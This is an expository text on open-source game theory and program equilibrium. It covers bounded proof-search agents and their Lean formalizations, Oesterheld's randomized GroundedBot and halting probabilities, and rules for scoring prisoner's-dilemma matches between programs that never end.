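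The two approaches also differ in who chooses between "I cooperate" and "I defect". In step-indexing, whoever wrote the model chose the statement, and two MirrorBots cooperated or defected depending on that choice, though their code stayed the same. With proof search, the agent's programmer chooses which statement the agent tries to prove. DupocBot and CupodBot are therefore different programs, and opponents can see the difference by reading their code.

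### Three Lean libraries from 2026

In 2026, researchers began using Lean to check results about proof-searching agents. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a library of nine programs that use bounded proof search. The library has hand-written proofs of the outcomes for the 45 possible pairings, which include each program against itself. A pipeline of AI agents proved 40 of these outcomes again without human help. The pipeline can also start from an English description of a strategy.

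A. M. Berns's library *ModalAgents* formalizes the agents of Barasz and colleagues. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library has no limits on proof length and no evaluator.

In Duclaux and colleagues' library, about 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean prove the degree-16 bound on how much computation it takes to check a proof. The library covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, and decides the outcomes of 69 of those pairs. Some outcomes hold for every budget and the rest for all sufficiently large budgets.

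One of the 69 is DupocBot against CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, as in the version without a limit, but could not prove it. They considered an argument from symmetry. Exchanging C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two should play opposite moves against each other. But the proof checker inside both agents might not treat C and D alike. For example, a statement about C could have a shorter proof than the matching statement about D.

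Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to remove this difficulty. It has one symbol for each move, and an axiom says that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. Exchanging the two symbols turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The rest of the argument has three steps:

- Suppose DupocBot plays *a* and CupodBot plays *b* when they meet.
- Exchange C and D throughout. DupocBot becomes CupodBot and now plays opposite(*a*) against what has become DupocBot.
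- This is the same game as before, in which CupodBot plays *b*, so *b* = opposite(*a*).

One of them therefore cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1, whatever their shared budget. The proof covers only systems with this symmetry, so the conjecture remains open for others.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who state that an agent called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is enough to prove this statement, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against any opponent, including CooperateBot, once its budget is large enough.

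### When the answer depends on a failed search

The nine undecided pairs all involve DupocBot or CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". In each of these pairs, an agent may need to prove that some search finds nothing.

DBot, for example, runs its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove in k symbols that DBot cooperates. DupocBot defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To prove that DBot cooperates, it therefore has to prove, within k symbols, that its own k-symbol search fails.

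A proof that the system cannot prove DefectBot cooperates within k symbols may be very long. The system can quickly prove that DefectBot does not cooperate, so a proof that it does would give a contradiction only slightly longer than itself. Showing that no proof of cooperation exists within k symbols therefore amounts to showing that the system has no contradiction of about k symbols.

For any fixed k, the system can go through every possible proof of up to k symbols and so prove that none reaches a contradiction, but writing out the whole check takes far more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues cite Friedman and Pudlák's result that ruling out these contradictions takes at least some small fixed power of k symbols. Whether about k symbols would be enough is an open problem.

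They also show that a proof of failure cannot always fit within the budget of the failed search. Their AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. A proof that the search fails would also prove that AntiBot defects, so if it had at most k symbols, AntiBot would have found it. Every such proof must therefore be longer than k symbols.

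For each undecided pair, Lean has checked which outcome follows from each answer. For example, if DupocBot finds its proof against DBot, both earn 2; otherwise DupocBot earns 3 and DBot earns −1. A larger budget does not obviously help, because it also lengthens the search whose failure DupocBot has to prove. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their tables that these proofs do not fit within the budget, but they label this a convention, and no theorem relies on it.

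Two opponents can behave identically and still differ in how hard it is to prove what they do. Duclaux and colleagues' CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent and CupodBot are the same program. When it meets DupocBot, this search fails and it cooperates. To prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to prove that the search fails, so this pair is also undecided. If CupodTrollBot compared the text of the two programs directly, it would make the same moves, and DupocBot could prove by a short calculation that it cooperates.

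If proofs can be any length, a stronger proof system solves the problem. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The second condition lets it exploit CooperateBot, unlike DupocBot. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false at level 0 and true from level 1 on, so Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. This axiom rules out level 0, so the search succeeds and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues also formalized a PrudentBot with a budget. Two copies of it cooperate if proofs of failure fit within the budget, and defect otherwise.

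### What proof search requires and what it misses

These results apply only if both agents can read each other's source code and use the same sound proof system. If the system could prove a false statement, DupocBot might cooperate with a defector. The results that rest on the bounded theorem also require large budgets. When the budget is too small for any proof, two DupocBots defect and two CupodBots cooperate, the reverse of what they do with large budgets.

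With a large enough budget, proof search can also find anything that a completed simulation would show, because writing out every step of a run that halts gives a proof of the move it returns. A proof can be much shorter than the run, and it can determine the outcome of a match in which simulating the opponent would never end, as with two DupocBots.

An agent that runs its opponent doesn't need to understand how the opponent works. DupocBot, however, defects against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is too tangled for a short proof that it cooperates. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards programmers for writing code that others can verify. But for opponents such as large neural networks, simulation may be the only option.

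A failed search also gives less information than a completed run. If DupocBot finds no proof, its opponent may defect, may run for ever, or may cooperate for reasons that take more than k symbols to prove. DupocBot defects in all of these cases. Against an opponent that cooperates, it earns 3 and the opponent earns −1, even though DupocBot would have cooperated if it had found a proof.

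## Simulation that stops by chance

Proof search halts because the budget is finite. A simulating agent can instead avoid endless regress by occasionally choosing a move without running anything. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that does this at random, called ε-grounded FairBot. We'll call it GroundedBot, since FairBot is already the name of a proof-searching agent.

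```
GroundedBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return run(opponent, GroundedBot)
```

When ε = 0, the program is MirrorBot. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

### Two GroundedBots

When two GroundedBots play with ε = 0.1, each run has a 10% chance of returning C at once and a 90% chance of starting another run. When a run returns C at once, every run above it copies that move, so the match returns C whenever it halts.

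The match needs more than *n* runs only if the first *n* all simulate, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. This is about 12% for *n* = 20 and about 1 in 38,000 for *n* = 100. The probability that the match never halts is at most 0.9ⁿ for every *n*, so it is zero. The average number of runs is the sum of the probabilities that there are more than 0, more than 1, more than 2 and so on, which is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

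We can also write an equation for the probability *x* that GroundedBot cooperates with itself:

*x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*

For any positive ε, the only solution is *x* = 1, whereas MirrorBot's equation, *x* = *x*, did not determine its move. Against ContraryBot, GroundedBot cooperates with probability *g* = ε + (1 − ε)*c*, where *c* = 1 − *g* is the probability that ContraryBot cooperates. The solution is *g* = 1/(2 − ε), or about 53% for ε = 0.1. With fuel, the moves of MirrorBot and ContraryBot depended on exactly where the organiser stopped the simulation. Here the stopping point is random, so the outcome is a probability for each move.

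GroundedBot also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. In our payoff table, cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player three. If an opponent cooperates with probability *q*, GroundedBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so the opponent's average payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

This increases with *q* as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects earns 0.3 on average, and one that always cooperates earns 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit, using our payoffs with one point added to each. Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, so MirrorBot and GroundedBot cooperate too.

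The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real match. GaugeBot broke this assumption by reading the remaining fuel. GroundedBot has no fuel to read. An opponent it simulates receives the same source code as in the real match, with new random numbers.

Oesterheld shows that GroundedBot also cooperates with the proof-searching FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, GroundedBot does too, whether it cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so Löb's theorem applies as it did for DupocBot and MirrorBot. PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and GroundedBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with GroundedBot if θ is at most 1 − ε.

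### Certain to halt, but not total

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements GroundedBot in Python as a short recursive class. A proof assistant has no built-in source of chance, so we must supply the random choices as data. Oesterheld models them as an infinite string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, GroundedBot cooperates outright when the next three bits are all 0. The program is then an ordinary function of its opponent and the string.

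This function is not total, because two GroundedBots simulate each other forever if the string contains only 1s. A random string has probability zero of being all 1s, but that string is still a possible input, so we cannot prove that every run halts.

Each nested run must also use new bits. If every run instead reads the same string from the beginning, then when the first run doesn't cooperate outright, none of the others will either, so the match halts only with probability ε. Resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every run would cause this error.

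### Fuel gives a lower bound

We can still use fuel to define an evaluator for GroundedBot. It returns the probability that the program has played C and the probability that it has played D, instead of a move.

```
chance 0       p          q = (0, 0)
chance (n + 1) (always C) q = (1, 0)
chance (n + 1) (always D) q = (0, 1)
chance (n + 1) mirror     q = chance n q mirror
chance (n + 1) contrary   q = swap (chance n q contrary)
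chance (n + 1) grounded   q = ε · (1, 0) + (1 − ε) · chance n q grounded
```

The last line averages the two things GroundedBot may do. `swap` exchanges the two numbers. The recursion is structural on the fuel. If ε is a fraction, all the results are fractions too.

For two GroundedBots, the result with *n* units is (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, 0). With ε = 0.1, the probability of C is 0.1 with one unit, 0.19 with two and about 0.88 with twenty. More fuel can raise either number but never lower it, which is the probabilistic form of monotonicity. Each result is therefore a lower bound on the final probability, and we define the outcome as the limit of these bounds.

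The two limits may add up to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the match never halts. Two MirrorBots get (0, 0) for every amount of fuel, so their match never halts. A program that plays C with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs two MirrorBots has limits (0.3, 0). Two GroundedBots have limits (1, 0), although no single amount of fuel gives this result.

We can state that a match halts with probability one without using real numbers. Stassen, Møgelberg and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Recursion and Probabilistic Choice in Guarded Type Theory*, compare limits by asking whether one sequence eventually comes within any given positive rational distance of another. For every positive rational δ, some amount of fuel must give a total halting probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 44 units are enough.

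If the evaluator returned a default move when the fuel ran out, that move would matter less as the fuel increased. With D as the default, a GroundedBot playing itself would defect with probability 12% on 20 units of fuel and almost never on 100. By contrast, the default would decide the outcome for two MirrorBots however much fuel they had.

### Why three players may never finish

With three players, the obvious extension of GroundedBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents, cooperating if both of them do. Each run now starts either no further runs or two, and it halts only if both of those halt. Assume that every run makes its own independent random choice, and let *h* be the probability that a run halts. Then

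*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*²,

which has the solutions *h* = 1 and *h* = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, these are 1 and 1/9.

Fuel shows which solution is correct. With no fuel, the probability of having halted is 0, and each extra unit applies the right-hand side of the equation once more. Cooper and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities never exceed ε/(1 − ε), because if one is at most this number, so is the next. The sequence also increases, and its limit must solve the equation. When ε is below 1/2, the limit is therefore ε/(1 − ε), the smaller solution. As with the partiality monad, running the programs gives the least fixed point.

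| Fuel | Two players: chance of having halted | Three players: chance of having halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.111 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.111 |

At ε = 0.1, a three-player run goes on forever with probability 8/9. Each run starts 1.8 others on average, so the expected number of runs at depth 10 is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A run halts with probability one only if ε is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the expected total number of runs is still infinite. At 0.6, it is 5.

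Such large values of ε weaken the threat to defect. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives one point to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps two points. If all three cooperate, each gets 3. A player who always defects against two of these GroundedBots gets 2 + 2ε on average, because each bot cooperates only when it doesn't simulate. This is more than 3 if ε is above 1/2. In this game, ε = 1/2 is the only value that guarantees halting and gives a player no reason to always defect.

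The same problem can occur with two players. Suppose TwiceBot twice simulates its opponent playing against TwiceBot, and cooperates if both runs return C. TwiceBot halts against CooperateBot, but when GroundedBot simulates TwiceBot, TwiceBot starts two new runs of GroundedBot, which gives the three-player equation. At ε = 0.1, GroundedBot halts against TwiceBot with probability 1/9, and TwiceBot halts against GroundedBot with probability 1/81. Whether GroundedBot halts with probability 1 therefore depends on its opponent. Against a program that loops without simulating anyone, GroundedBot halts only with probability ε.

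### Choosing the depth first

Three GroundedBots can avoid the problem if each simulates one other player, chosen at random. Each run then starts at most one more, so the match halts with probability one. Cooper and colleagues show that this gives a cooperative equilibrium in their three-player Prisoner's Dilemma when ε is at most 1/3. This approach fails in games where a player has to punish one particular opponent. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may only have been responding to a defection by player 3 deeper in the simulation.

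Their general solution is to choose the depth before starting any simulation. Each program receives an infinite sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. With ε = 0.1 and the sequence 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, …, this count, T, is 2. If T is 0, the program chooses a move without simulating. Otherwise it removes between 1 and T numbers from the front of the sequence and runs all the programs, including itself, on the rest. In the example, the simulated programs have T = 1 if one number is removed and T = 0 if two are.

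T now works like fuel, because each nested run has a smaller value of T. If all the players use programs of this kind with the same ε, a proof assistant could accept an evaluator that takes T as an input and recurses on it. Only the search for T can run forever, with probability zero. Cooper and colleagues also prove that these programs halt with probability one against some other kinds of opponent, under conditions that include not simulating themselves.

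The number of runs is still a problem. With three players, a program with count T starts three runs for each smaller count, so the total, including the first run, is 4ᵀ. For T = 9, this is 262,144 runs, but most repeat the same calculations, and only 27 different simulations are needed. If the programs store and reuse results, the average running time becomes finite, as long as choosing a move from the simulated results is fast enough.

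In one version of this method, all the players receive the same random sequence. In another, each player has a private sequence and passes shortened copies of it to the programs it simulates. Both versions halt with probability one, but sharing the sequence affects which agreements the programs can enforce. With a shared sequence, they can achieve any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to by punishing it.

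A game between three pirates shows why private sequences are weaker than shared ones. The pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose that one pirate defects with probability 3/4, and that each of the others detects this and hires a lawyer with probability 3/4, independently. They both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate earns 10.75 on average and gains by defecting. Defecting in response doesn't remove the gain either. With a shared sequence, the other two can detect the defection in the same cases and hire their lawyers together. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game.

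### Delay and probability together

The delay monad describes a run as a chain of steps, with no place for a random choice. Stassen and colleagues add one by making each stage a finite probability distribution. Some of the probability goes to values that are available now, and the rest to computations that continue one step later. GroundedBot's match against itself becomes:

```
g = now C       with probability ε
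    later g     with probability 1 − ε
```

Guarded type theory allows the definition because `g` refers to itself only under `later`. Stassen and colleagues define the probability that a computation finishes within *n* steps and prove that it never falls as *n* grows. They also consider computations of the same form as `g`, which return a fixed value with some probability and otherwise start again. For any target probability below 1, there is a finite number of steps within which such a computation returns its value with at least that probability. In this sense, `g` approaches a computation that returns C immediately.

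Stassen and colleagues' construction needs features that ordinary Rocq and Lean lack. It uses Clocked Cubical Type Theory, which has both guarded recursion and types defined together with rules for when their elements are equal. They call this the only existing type theory with everything they need, and it is implemented as an experimental extension of Agda.

We could also try combining delay and probability in the opposite order, so that a run takes some steps and then returns a complete distribution over moves. This requires a rule for moving the steps outside a random choice. Møgelberg and Zwart prove that no such rule satisfies the usual laws for combining monads. One difficulty is that a random choice between `x` and `x` should be the same as `x`. If we run the two branches one after the other, the choice takes twice as many steps as `x`. If we run them in parallel, it takes the same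 number, but the rule gives the wrong number of steps when one delayed computation contains another. The parallel rule works if we ignore finite differences in the number of steps.

Even then, the result for two GroundedBots is different. The parallel rule needs the results of both branches of a choice before it can return a distribution. One branch of `g` returns C immediately, but the other contains `g` again, so the rule never returns a distribution. The match therefore counts as endless, even though it halts with probability one. This order of combination suits checking whether every possible run halts. Not every run does for two GroundedBots, since they might choose to simulate every time.

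## The payoff of a match that never ends

GroundedBot gives its opponent a reason to cooperate, and MirrorBot seems to do the same, since it copies whatever its opponent does. To work out whether two players would both submit MirrorBot, we need to know what they would earn. But a match between two MirrorBots never ends, so it produces no moves to look up in the payoff table. We therefore need a rule that assigns payoffs to such matches.

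### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses this term for a pair of programs if neither player can earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Let *U*₁(*p*, *q*) and *U*₂(*p*, *q*) be the players' payoffs when player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*. The pair is an equilibrium if

*U*₁(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*′, *q*) and *U*₂(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*₂(*p*, *q*′)

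for all permitted programs *p*′ and *q*′.

The definition compares the pair with every permitted alternative, so it requires payoffs even for programs that nobody intends to submit. For example, two copies of Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, earn 2 each. A player who switches to another program faces D, and earns 0 or −1 if the new program halts. If it runs forever, the payoff table has no entry for the result, and the player would gain by switching if we valued that result at more than 2. So even for this pair, we need either a payoff for every permitted alternative or a rule that excludes some of them.

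### What a player can earn against MirrorBot

Suppose one player keeps MirrorBot and the other switches to a program *p*. MirrorBot's move is the result of `run(p, MirrorBot)`, which also determines *p*'s move. If *p* is deterministic and halts, both programs therefore make the same move, so the player who switched earns 2 or 0. If *p* is deterministic and doesn't halt, MirrorBot doesn't halt either. A program that always halts and plays C with probability *q* earns 3*q* − *q* = 2*q* on average, which is at most 2.

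This assumes that *p* cannot tell a simulation from the real match, whereas GaugeBot could by reading its fuel. Two MirrorBots are then an equilibrium if each player gets at least 2 from their endless match. If they get less, either player can do better by switching to CooperateBot and earning 2.

| Rule for endless matches | Payoff to each of two MirrorBots | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only sets of programs in which every pair halts | none, because nobody can submit MirrorBot | the question does not arise |
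| Default move C | 2 | yes |
| Default move D | 0 | no |
| Separate payoff *v* | *v* | only if *v* ≥ 2 |
| No payoff | undefined | no |

The rules also differ in who has to notice that a match will never end, and who has to do something about it.

### Keeping endless matches out

Duclaux and colleagues require every program to halt against every other program and against itself. Both players choose from the same finite set of programs, which must include CooperateBot and DefectBot. Every pair of programs therefore has a payoff, and a pair of DefectBots is always an equilibrium, because any program in the set earns 0 or −1 against DefectBot.

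Someone has to check the programs before play so that nobody has to notice a failure during it. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, so the usual solution is to restrict the language. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, and its programs can compare each other's text but cannot run each other, so they all halt. For other languages, he requires each program to reach a move regardless of the other players' programs. Taken literally, this is stricter than the rule of Duclaux and colleagues. Their EBot halts against every program in their library, but because it simulates its opponent, it would never move against one that loops.

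Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) describes a model by Peters and Szentes in which players submit formulas of arithmetic. This is equivalent to letting them submit total functions that may need an oracle for the halting problem. Every pair of submissions has an outcome, but no algorithm can compute the outcome for every pair.

Requiring every pair to halt doesn't always determine which programs to admit. Suppose a programmer repairs MirrorBot by making it cooperate immediately with an exact copy of itself. Two copies now halt and earn 2 each, and this is an equilibrium because the program still acts like MirrorBot against every other program. A second programmer makes the same repair but leaves an extra space in the code. Each repaired program halts against itself, but the two simulate each other for ever, so the organiser can admit either one but not both.

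The rule also excludes some pairs that do halt. MirrorBot and the proof-searching DupocBot cooperate if DupocBot's budget is large enough. Neither player gains by switching, since nobody can earn more than 2 against MirrorBot, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But the rule excludes this equilibrium because both players choose from the same set, so MirrorBot would also have to halt against itself, and it doesn't.

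### Choosing a move for the program

A default move is easiest to justify when it is what happens if nobody acts. In Tennenholtz's example, C means opening some of one's disk space to the public, and D means keeping it closed. If a program never gives an instruction, the disk stays closed, so the default is D, and nobody has to detect the endless run or enforce a rule. If both players submit MirrorBot, both disks stay closed, and either player could do better by submitting CooperateBot instead. If C means leaving a neighbour alone, the natural default is C, and two MirrorBots are an equilibrium.

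Any other default needs someone with the authority to act for the player, which the organiser may not have. Tennenholtz points out that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their moves. The organiser would also have to identify the endless matches. Applying the default to exactly those matches requires solving the halting problem, or a proof for each match. An organiser who can only set a time limit will also assign the default to slow programs that would eventually halt.

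We could also choose an outcome without running the programs by looking for moves that satisfy every program's conditions, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge do in *Program equilibrium* (2011). For two MirrorBots, both moves qualify, so we would still have to choose one to find out whether the pair is an equilibrium.

### A separate payoff for not finishing

Another option is to add a "no outcome" result worth *v* to each player. This suits a negotiation that collapses if either side never answers. The loss may follow without anyone enforcing it, or a referee may impose a fine, but then the referee must decide when a program has failed.

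Two MirrorBots are an equilibrium both with *v* = 2 and with default C, but the two rules differ in other games. Against DefectBot, a program that never halts earns 2 under the first rule but −1 under the second, which counts it as a cooperator. If *v* is above 0, two DefectBots are no longer an equilibrium, because either player would do better by running for ever. A default move is the better model if a program that never moves is still vulnerable to its opponent.

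A low payoff discourages endless runs. Tennenholtz suggests giving a very low payoff to a player who submits a faulty program and very high payoffs to everyone else. No player then gains by submitting a faulty program, so his results don't change.

Fortnow allows arbitrary programs and reduces each player's payoff as that player's program runs. After *t* steps, a payoff *u* is worth δᵗ*u*, where δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts gets 0, which is also the limit of δᵗ*u* as *t* grows. If only one player's program halts, that player gets the best payoff its move could have earned, discounted by its own running time. Fortnow says his results also hold with the worst payoff, but he doesn't want to punish one player because the other's program takes too long.

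Fortnow's model requires all payoffs to be at least 0, because otherwise a player about to lose a point could make the loss smaller by stalling. His version of the Prisoner's Dilemma adds one point to each of our payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff normally makes no difference to a game, but here the payoff for not halting stays at 0, which is the payoff for mutual defection in our table and for cooperating with a defector in his. Two MirrorBots are not an equilibrium in his version, because they get 0 each and either player could earn slightly less than 3 by switching to CooperateBot.

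The payoff of 0 can also create an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Suppose two players each name an integer. The larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. This game has no ordinary equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a large enough number. In Fortnow's solution, each player's program names 1 if it recognises the other as its intended partner. Otherwise, it runs the other program and names a number one higher than its answer. A player who submits a different program either loses or never gets an answer, and earns 0 either way. The original pair earns almost 50 each.

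### Leaving the payoff undefined

Cooper and colleagues decide whether a program is a best response by comparing it only with alternatives that halt with probability one against the other players' programs. Two MirrorBots cannot be an equilibrium, because their match never ends and so has no payoff. MirrorBot can still form an equilibrium with GroundedBot if ε is at most 2/3, since only that pair has to halt.

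This rule sets the limits of a theorem and does not tell an organiser what to do if someone submits a program that loops. It can also make threats too powerful. Consider BullyBot:

```
BullyBot(opponent):
    if run(opponent, BullyBot) = C:
        return D
    else:
        loop forever
```

When BullyBot plays CooperateBot, BullyBot earns 3 and CooperateBot earns −1. CooperateBot's player would like to switch to DefectBot, but BullyBot would then loop, so the comparison leaves DefectBot out. Every remaining alternative also cooperates and earns −1. The pair therefore meets the definition of an equilibrium, although CooperateBot's player could normally guarantee at least 0 by defecting.

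Cooper and colleagues prevent this when they study general simulation-based programs. They require that the programs still halt if we replace one of them with any program that halts on every input where the original halted. BullyBot and CooperateBot fail this test because BullyBot loops if we replace CooperateBot with DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues also exclude BullyBot, since their sets must contain DefectBot.

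If an endless match gave both players a payoff of −1 or less, BullyBot's threat would still work. Under Fortnow's rule, the threat would fail because DefectBot's player would receive the best payoff for playing D. If an endless match were scored using a default move, a player would also gain by switching to DefectBot, earning 3 if the default is C and 0 if it is D.

### If every match has a deadline

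The payoff of an endless match matters even though every real tournament has a deadline. A model of such a tournament has to include what the deadline measures and what happens when it is reached, and both can affect which programs are in equilibrium.

Under the fuel evaluator with default C, two MirrorBots earn 2 each with any amount of fuel *N*, as they did when we applied default C to endless matches. But if the players know *N*, the pair is no longer an equilibrium. A player can switch to a program that runs a second program and copies its move. The second does the same with a third, and so on, until the last one plays D. The player makes the chain long enough to need exactly *N* units of fuel.

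In its own match, the new program has *N* units and plays D. MirrorBot simulates it with *N* − 1 units, so the fuel runs out just before the last program can play. The default, C, passes back up the chain and MirrorBot copies it, so the new program earns 3. Unlike GaugeBot, the new program never reads its remaining fuel. Without a limit, it would defect and earn 0 against MirrorBot.

Choosing *N* at random doesn't help if the players know the largest possible value. Suppose *N* is between 1 and 1,000, and the chain needs 1,000 units of fuel. If *N* is below 1,000, both programs run out and play C, so the player still earns 2. If *N* is 1,000, the player earns 3.

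The result changes if *N* has no maximum. Suppose the organiser starts with one unit and adds another with probability 1 − ε, repeating this until no unit is added. If a program plays C when it has *n* units, its player loses one point when *N* = *n* but gains three when *N* = *n* + 1, because MirrorBot then simulates the program with *n* units. The second case is 1 − ε times as likely as the first, so cooperating raises the player's expected score at every *n* if 3(1 − ε) is greater than 1. Two MirrorBots are therefore an equilibrium if ε is below 2/3, the same condition under which GroundedBot gives its opponent a reason to cooperate.

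If the deadline limits the number of instructions instead of the number of nested runs, MirrorBot uses part of the allowance before its simulation starts. A player then has more ways to build a program that finishes in the real match but not in the simulation.

Fortnow sets no fixed deadline, but his discount still depends on how we count steps. He describes a chess game in which a win is worth 100 and a loss is worth 1, with a discount factor of δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² per step. After about 4.6 trillion steps, a win is worth less than resigning immediately. Perfect play is therefore no longer an equilibrium if it requires a much longer search.

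Critch and colleagues write the search limit and default action into the code of their proof-searching agents, so opponents can read both before the match. A tournament organiser's deadline, however, appears in neither player's program.
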